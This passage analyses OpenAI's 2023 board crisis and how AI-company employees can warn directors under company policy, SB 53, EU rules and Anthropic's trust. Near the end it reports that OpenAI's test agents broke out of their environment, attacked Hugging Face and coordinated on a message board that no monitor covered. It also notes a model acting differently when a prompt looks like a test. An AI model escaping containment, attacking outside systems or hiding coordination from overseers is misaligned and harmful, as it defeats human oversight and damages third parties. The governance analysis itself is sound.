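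The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. OpenAI's stated purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so closing the company could in some circumstances serve that purpose. Sutskever accepted this in principle, but he thought the answer to whether it would do so that weekend was "definitely 'No'". Toner's reply was also a terrible thing to say to a room of people who had spent years building the company and had just lost their boss without learning why.

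Sutskever, the directors' main source inside the boardroom, had agreed with the other three that Altman should go, but they disagreed about what should come next. He testified that over the weekend they discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He was very unhappy about it, but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. The idea lasted only briefly.

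Murati's behaviour is harder to understand. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with directors had contributed to it.

Murati says she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She described her concerns as "completely management related". She told the court that the board had not been transparent or followed a process people could trust, and that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her criticism of Altman was consistent with wanting him to stay. Many people complain about a boss because they want the boss to behave better, and her 2022 document reads like an attempt to get Altman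 to do that. The directors seem to have taken her evidence against him as support for dismissing him.

Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. When he asked how things were going, she replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). He offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So by early Monday she had heard the board's reasons, several of which must have been familiar to her, and she still hoped that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, could reverse the decision.

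That Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. In a second statement, it said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it again gave staff nothing they could check. Within days more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. They objected to how the board had dismissed Altman. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed.

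Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He said he was not worried about losing his shares, then worth about $4 billion.

Other employees also had a lot of money at stake. During the talks about moving everyone to Microsoft, Lightcap estimated that paying staff for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, according to trial exhibits reproduced by Heath. Employees who expected the company to collapse without Altman had a strong reason to sign the letter whether or not Altman had misled Murati about a safety review. Many probably also liked him or disliked what the board had done. The letter doesn't show how many signed for each reason, and it is poor evidence of whether the accusations were true, since most signatories had never seen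 the memo.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left it, and D'Angelo stayed.

### The case for Altman and against the process

The new board set up a special committee of Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. On 8 December it hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the previous board and OpenAI executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

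WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The findings are compatible because a board may usually dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even when the facts don't compel it to. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what it had told investors and customers.

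This is compatible with McCauley's list, even though three of the six incidents on it involve safety reviews. The directors' complaint about those incidents was mainly that Altman had given them or Murati false or incomplete information, and they could object to that without believing that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Toner had also rejected speculation that a frightening technical advance led to the dismissal.

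WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting "a full inquiry" or giving him an opportunity to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had voted for it, later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

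Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI". He also told reporters that the previous board had acted in good faith, according to The Sunday Post. When Toner repeated her accusations in 2024, OpenAI said it was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject and pointed to the review, Fortune (2024) reported.

WilmerHale heard from far more people than the old board appears to have, and both sides could take part. Taylor and Summers later wrote that Toner and McCauley had given it ample input. But OpenAI published only a summary, which doesn't describe individual incidents, so readers can't tell from it whether Altman misquoted Kwon or McCauley. The lawyers did conclude that the announcement of 17 November accurately described the old board's decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors believed Altman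 had not been candid with them, but not that their belief was correct.

McCauley doubted whether Taylor could judge Altman impartially. Altman had previously proposed Taylor as a director, and she thought Taylor had said, when D'Angelo interviewed him, that he had known Altman for a long time. Zilis was concerned that the law firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. These doubts would matter less if OpenAI had published the findings on each incident, because outsiders could then have compared them with the testimony.

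### What more interviews could have changed

Conversations with Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon might have taken half an hour each, and the directors would have gained most from talking to Kwon. If he had confirmed that the legal department never exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review, they would have had two first-hand accounts to compare with Altman's messages. If he had said there was a muddle, they would have known not to rely on one of their best examples. Lightcap could have told them where the Y Combinator story came from, and Yoon could have explained the meetings with Murati.

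More interviews could also have made the decision easier to explain. With a confirmed date, a document and two witnesses, the directors could have described an incident to the executives on the Friday without citing Murati. This would have protected her only partly, because Altman knew whom he had told about the legal department. But several of their other examples didn't need a confidential source. They could have said publicly that Altman released ChatGPT without telling them, or that he had not disclosed his ownership of the startup fund, probably without exposing any employee.

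The directors would also have heard from people who disagreed. McGrew, Ryder and Welinder might have supported Sutskever's account, or might have said that Altman was disorganised but honest and that most of the company would leave with him. The directors were badly wrong about how staff would react, and Sutskever, who worked there every day, was wrong too. They could have anticipated the reaction if they had spoken to a few more people who did not already want Altman gone.

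But each extra conversation increased the risk that Altman would find out. If each of the six colleagues (Kwon, Lightcap, Yoon, McGrew, Ryder and Welinder) had a 10% chance of letting him find out, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). He could then have lobbied the directors one by one, and he needed to win over only one of the four. Sutskever had reason to fear that the discussions would disappear. The outside directors might have reduced this risk by holding the interviews on a single day, or by suspending Altman while an outside firm investigated, but a suspension could have set off the same revolt.

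Even with better evidence, the staff would still have had their shares and Microsoft's offer of jobs. Employees could have believed every claim about the safety review and still preferred Altman to the collapse of the company. Some might reasonably have thought a formal warning or a stronger board was the right response, and WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require removal is consistent with that view.

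Murati might not have changed her mind either, since she had supplied much of the evidence and had heard the directors' reasons by early Monday. The directors most needed to learn from her whether she would defend the dismissal to her own team and admit her part in it. Asking her before 16 November would have meant revealing their plan, but if she had said no, they could still have chosen something less drastic while Altman was chief executive.

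## How AI companies connect staff to directors

An OpenAI employee who wants to warn the board now has more official ways to do so than Mira Murati had in 2023. The company runs an anonymous reporting line, its board has a safety committee, and since January 2026 a California law has required large AI developers to share employees' anonymous reports with their directors. But a company department usually reads the reports first, and the rules mostly cover dangerous technology and broken laws. They may not cover what senior staff told the directors in 2023, which was that the chief executive misled people.

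### OpenAI's Integrity Line

In June 2024, three months after OpenAI published the WilmerHale findings, a group of insiders publicly called for better protection for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and the company's safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

OpenAI (2026) issued its current rules, the Raising Concerns Policy, in January. An employee who suspects misconduct can go to a manager, the personnel, legal, security or compliance departments, or the hotline, now called the Integrity Line, but the policy doesn't list any directors as contacts. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". If the allegation is serious, the company may notify the board's audit committee. The company checks for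 conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but the policy doesn't identify the appropriate manager when the chief executive is accused.

When a concern is about the safety of OpenAI's technology, the compliance department, which manages the Integrity Line, reviews it with in-house experts. The department may then send the concern to senior managers, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may take no further action if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with the matter.

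Suppose a researcher reports that her team cut short a test of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Compliance asks the head of testing, who explains that everyone relevant agreed to shorten it. Compliance closes the case, and the committee never hears about the test. As with the pump company's battery, each person has behaved reasonably, and the directors don't know anything is missing.

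OpenAI's hotline lets the company ask an anonymous reporter questions and get answers, which a survey with added noise can't do. OpenAI promises that it has no access to data that would identify the reporter.

The policy would fit some of the 2023 complaints badly. Fortune (2025) cites an Atlantic article reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people). Her statement was a judgement of a person, while the policy's safety category covers risks from OpenAI's products and models. The policy's definition of misconduct excludes "purely interpersonal issues" unless they involve a breach of law or policy, and a compliance officer could in good faith decide that a chief executive telling two colleagues opposite things is such an issue. Murati's claim that Altman misquoted the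 legal department about a safety review would be more likely to qualify, because the policy lists failure to follow the company's safety rules as an example of a safety concern.

OpenAI defines retaliation fairly broadly, to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is probably how a boss would describe punishing a critic.

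AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that employees normally can't enforce such policies in court. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most people may try their own company first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

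### Access to staff under the 2025 agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments.

OpenAI's nonprofit has something close to a right to question staff. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including "employees of the PBC" (the public benefit corporation). The nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) similarly lists "access to employees".

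This clause goes further than the right to records in Delaware's corporation statute. It also covers software, research and operational support, so its drafters may have been thinking of engineers lent to charitable projects. Still, a committee that wanted a researcher to explain a test could reasonably rely on it.

But the right belongs to the nonprofit's board, not to individual directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who opposed the reorganisation, found that all the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company refused to make a researcher available, the directors who wanted to hear from her would need a majority of the nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, the company's chief executive.

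Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the agreements bar the chair from the company's board so that at least one person owes a duty only to the nonprofit. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he too observes the company's board without a vote. These rights give both men the same access to information as the company's directors, but those directors mostly read what managers have written.

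Altman, or somebody he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own tests. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. *Not For Private Gain*, however, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it has none, its part-time directors must do any interviewing themselves.

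### Reports to directors under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The whistleblower section, in the text that FindLaw (2026) reproduces, works roughly as follows at a large developer:

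1. An employee whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents comes to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the act.
2. The employee reports this through an internal process that the company must provide, anonymously if they wish.
3. The company tells the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done.
4. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty doesn't extend to an officer or director whom the employee has accused.
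5. If the company punishes the employee, he or she can sue.

A catastrophic risk is one that could endanger 50 lives or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. Employees need only believe in good faith that the company poses such a risk to use the internal process. The ban on retaliation protects them only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is harder to show. The law covers only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. Employees in other roles still have the state's general protection for reporting violations.

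The fourth step matters most to directors because they receive the reports themselves, whether or not a compliance officer thinks the reports deserve attention. At OpenAI, a qualifying report should reach the company's board within a few months even if compliance has closed it. Kolter should see it too, since he receives what that board regularly gets.

The exclusion of an accused officer only releases the company from its duty to show him the report. It doesn't forbid anyone to show it to him, and his fellow officers, some of whom may owe him their jobs, still receive it. A chief executive who isn't accused also receives the report, so he will see one about a skipped test that doesn't mention him, and it may well identify the tester.

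The law protects employees' reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. A private telephone call to a director may not be protected, because a single director can't give an employee orders. A court might interpret the law more generously, but an employee who relied on that would be taking a risk.

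Once a dispute starts, the act protects an employee considerably better than a company policy does. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A chief executive who claims to have dismissed the head of product over a late launch would need good records of earlier complaints about late launches. A judge can also order the company to hold off on the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

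SB 53 covers dishonesty only indirectly. OpenAI faces penalties under the act if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, a set of safety rules it published in May 2026, so a lie that led staff to skip a required step might count as a breach. Not For Private Gain, however, describes that framework as narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and largely about models released to outsiders. An employee who reports a skipped test on an internal model may therefore be reporting a broken company promise that isn't a breach of the law. Tech Policy Press also criticises the act for leaving out lawful federal activity that could be catastrophic.

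### Protection in Europe

European Union law protects a wider group of people, so OpenAI's appendix for EU countries extends its policy, where the law requires, to former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members. OpenAI promises not to disclose the identity of anyone who makes a report, or any information that could reveal it "directly or indirectly", to anyone except authorised staff, unless that person explicitly consents or the law requires it.

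This directly addresses the risk that a question will reveal its source, but it could also keep information from directors. If only two people were at a meeting, compliance may need the employee's permission before it can tell the board what happened there.

EU reports at OpenAI also go first to compliance. In limited cases the law may protect people who go public, for example if the company has ignored a report for too long or the danger is imminent. A newspaper article would reach the directors and the chief executive at about the same time.

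### Anthropic's trust and its board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined the trust in 2026, Anthropic said the trustees also advise the board and managers on critical decisions.

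An employee could write to a trustee, who could then press the directors to investigate. But trustees are not directors, and it isn't clear that SB 53 protects reports made to them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether trustees may call in staff for questioning.

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI in 2023, the chair would be a poor person to approach with a complaint about the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, as both president and chair of the board. Daniela Amodei would receive the report even if an employee used the SB 53 process to accuse her brother. The employee would do better to approach a director chosen by the trust. In October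 2026, loops listed three: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Hastings had directors observe management meetings at Netflix, so he presumably already believes that directors can learn from staff.

The trust's fourth seat was vacant at the time, and the company's certificate let the chief executive break a tied vote. If the trust's three directors had wanted to remove Amodei and the other three hadn't, he might have been able to break the tie himself. Anthropic expected to change its structure again when it went public.

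Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees get a separate class of shares that can vote on a few subjects. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors may therefore rely on evidence from people who could vote to reverse the board's decision. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get similar influence in 2023.

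Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq as a "controlled company" because its founders hold more than half the votes. Controlled companies are exempt from several of Nasdaq's governance rules, but Anthropic's independent directors must still hold regular executive sessions, which neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei can attend. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public by 2027. If it listed on the New York Stock Exchange, it would also need an internal audit department and would have to publish a way for employees and others to contact its non-management directors.

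Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, reports that Anthropic had revised its own whistleblower arrangements before OpenAI did.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Does it reach directors without passing the chief executive? | Who filters it? | Can directors ask questions back? | What protects the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Sometimes, if compliance sends the concern to a board committee | Compliance, with in-house experts | Yes, through compliance | Anonymity and a company ban on retaliation |
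| SB 53's internal process | Yes, but the chief executive gets the report too unless it accuses him | The company runs the process but must share the reports | The law doesn't provide for it | Anonymity, and a right to sue if punished |
| OpenAI nonprofit's access to staff | Yes, if the directors ask for somebody | The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman | Yes, in person | Nothing in the agreements |
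| EU rules, as OpenAI applies them | Sometimes, as with the Integrity Line | Compliance | Yes, through compliance | Secrecy about anything that could identify the reporter, and a ban on retaliation |
| Anthropic's trust | Not directly, but trustees choose most directors | The trustees | Only if a trustee puts them in touch | Unclear |
| Independent directors' sessions under Nasdaq rules | Yes, if they invite somebody | The independent directors | Yes, in person | Nothing in the rule |

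Directors can question employees most freely through the channels that give employees the least protection. OpenAI's committee could avoid this problem by using its access to employees to interview all safety staff on a fixed schedule, so that nobody who had also used the Integrity Line would stand out.

### What staff noticed before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself.) Drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, Not For Private Gain reconstructed what employees had noticed beforehand.

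- **May:** A team saw that agents working on separate tasks were writing to one another on an improvised message board, but nobody understood the significance.
- **27 June:** Responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired.
- **7 July:** The company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

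OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack that followed. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the directors about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee, which was to oversee the investigation afterwards, had heard of the earlier failures to contain the agents. There is also no public evidence that an employee tried to warn directors and failed.

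The employees may not have thought they had anything to report. A responder who believes that an evaluation can safely continue has no reason to call a hotline about it. A director who sat in on the team's incident meetings might have asked why agents on separate tasks were talking to each other, although the director could have missed the problem too. The committee could also ask the safety teams every month what they had seen that they couldn't explain. Staff could answer without accusing a colleague or being sure that something was wrong.

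Quarterly reports would probably have come too late. SB 53 requires a company to share its reports once each quarter, so it could share them on 1 April and not again until 30 September. A warning from the end of May could then have waited four months to reach directors, and the attack came within two months.

### Few people can judge the evidence

The pump company's directors can understand "four pumps out of 200 stopped", but they would struggle with a report that a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the complexity and opacity of AI models as a reason to protect the experts who work on them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that whoever receives a warning must be able to understand it, test it and decide what to do. California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert for this. A board needs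 one at least as much, because it may have to decide within days whether to stop a release.

Christiano's appointment should help OpenAI's committee, since he knows enough to ask a researcher follow-up questions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks well suited to governance but not to AI safety. Trustees can hire advisers, but an adviser who depends on the company for information or future work has some of the same problems as an employee.

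Scarce expertise also makes a director's sources easier to identify. If only five employees can run a certain test and a director asks an informed question about it, executives can narrow the possible sources to those five.

### Shares and silence

Employees at these companies can lose money by speaking up, even if nobody finds out. Suppose a researcher holds $10 million in shares, and her anonymous warning delays a release. If the share price falls 5%, she loses $500,000. A ban on retaliation doesn't protect her from this loss, because the fall in the share price isn't retaliation. Her colleagues lose money too, so they may be quick to tell her that the problem is minor.

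Shares can also encourage people to report a danger. If the researcher thinks the model will cause a disaster that halves the company's value, warning the directors protects her $10 million. The directors are therefore more likely to hear about dangers that would hurt the company soon than about those that would mostly hurt other people or happen after she had sold her shares.

The prospect of profit may influence directors too. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

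### Work that no employee sees

Direct access helps directors only if some employee knows what happened. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 working days to read them all. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on those evaluations. If a director had interviewed an engineer in early July, the engineer could have described a crashed server and a repair, but not what the agents were planning.

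The best evidence of what AI agents did is the record of their actions and messages. Directors who ask a manager what the agents did get a second-hand account, which may be based on another AI system's summary. To check that account, a board committee has to give the full record to a specialist it chooses.

As agents take over more of the work, directors would have fewer employees with first-hand knowledge to ask and would depend more on complete records. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. Records can be lost, as when OpenAI accidentally wiped its agents' message board while rebuilding the server they had crashed.
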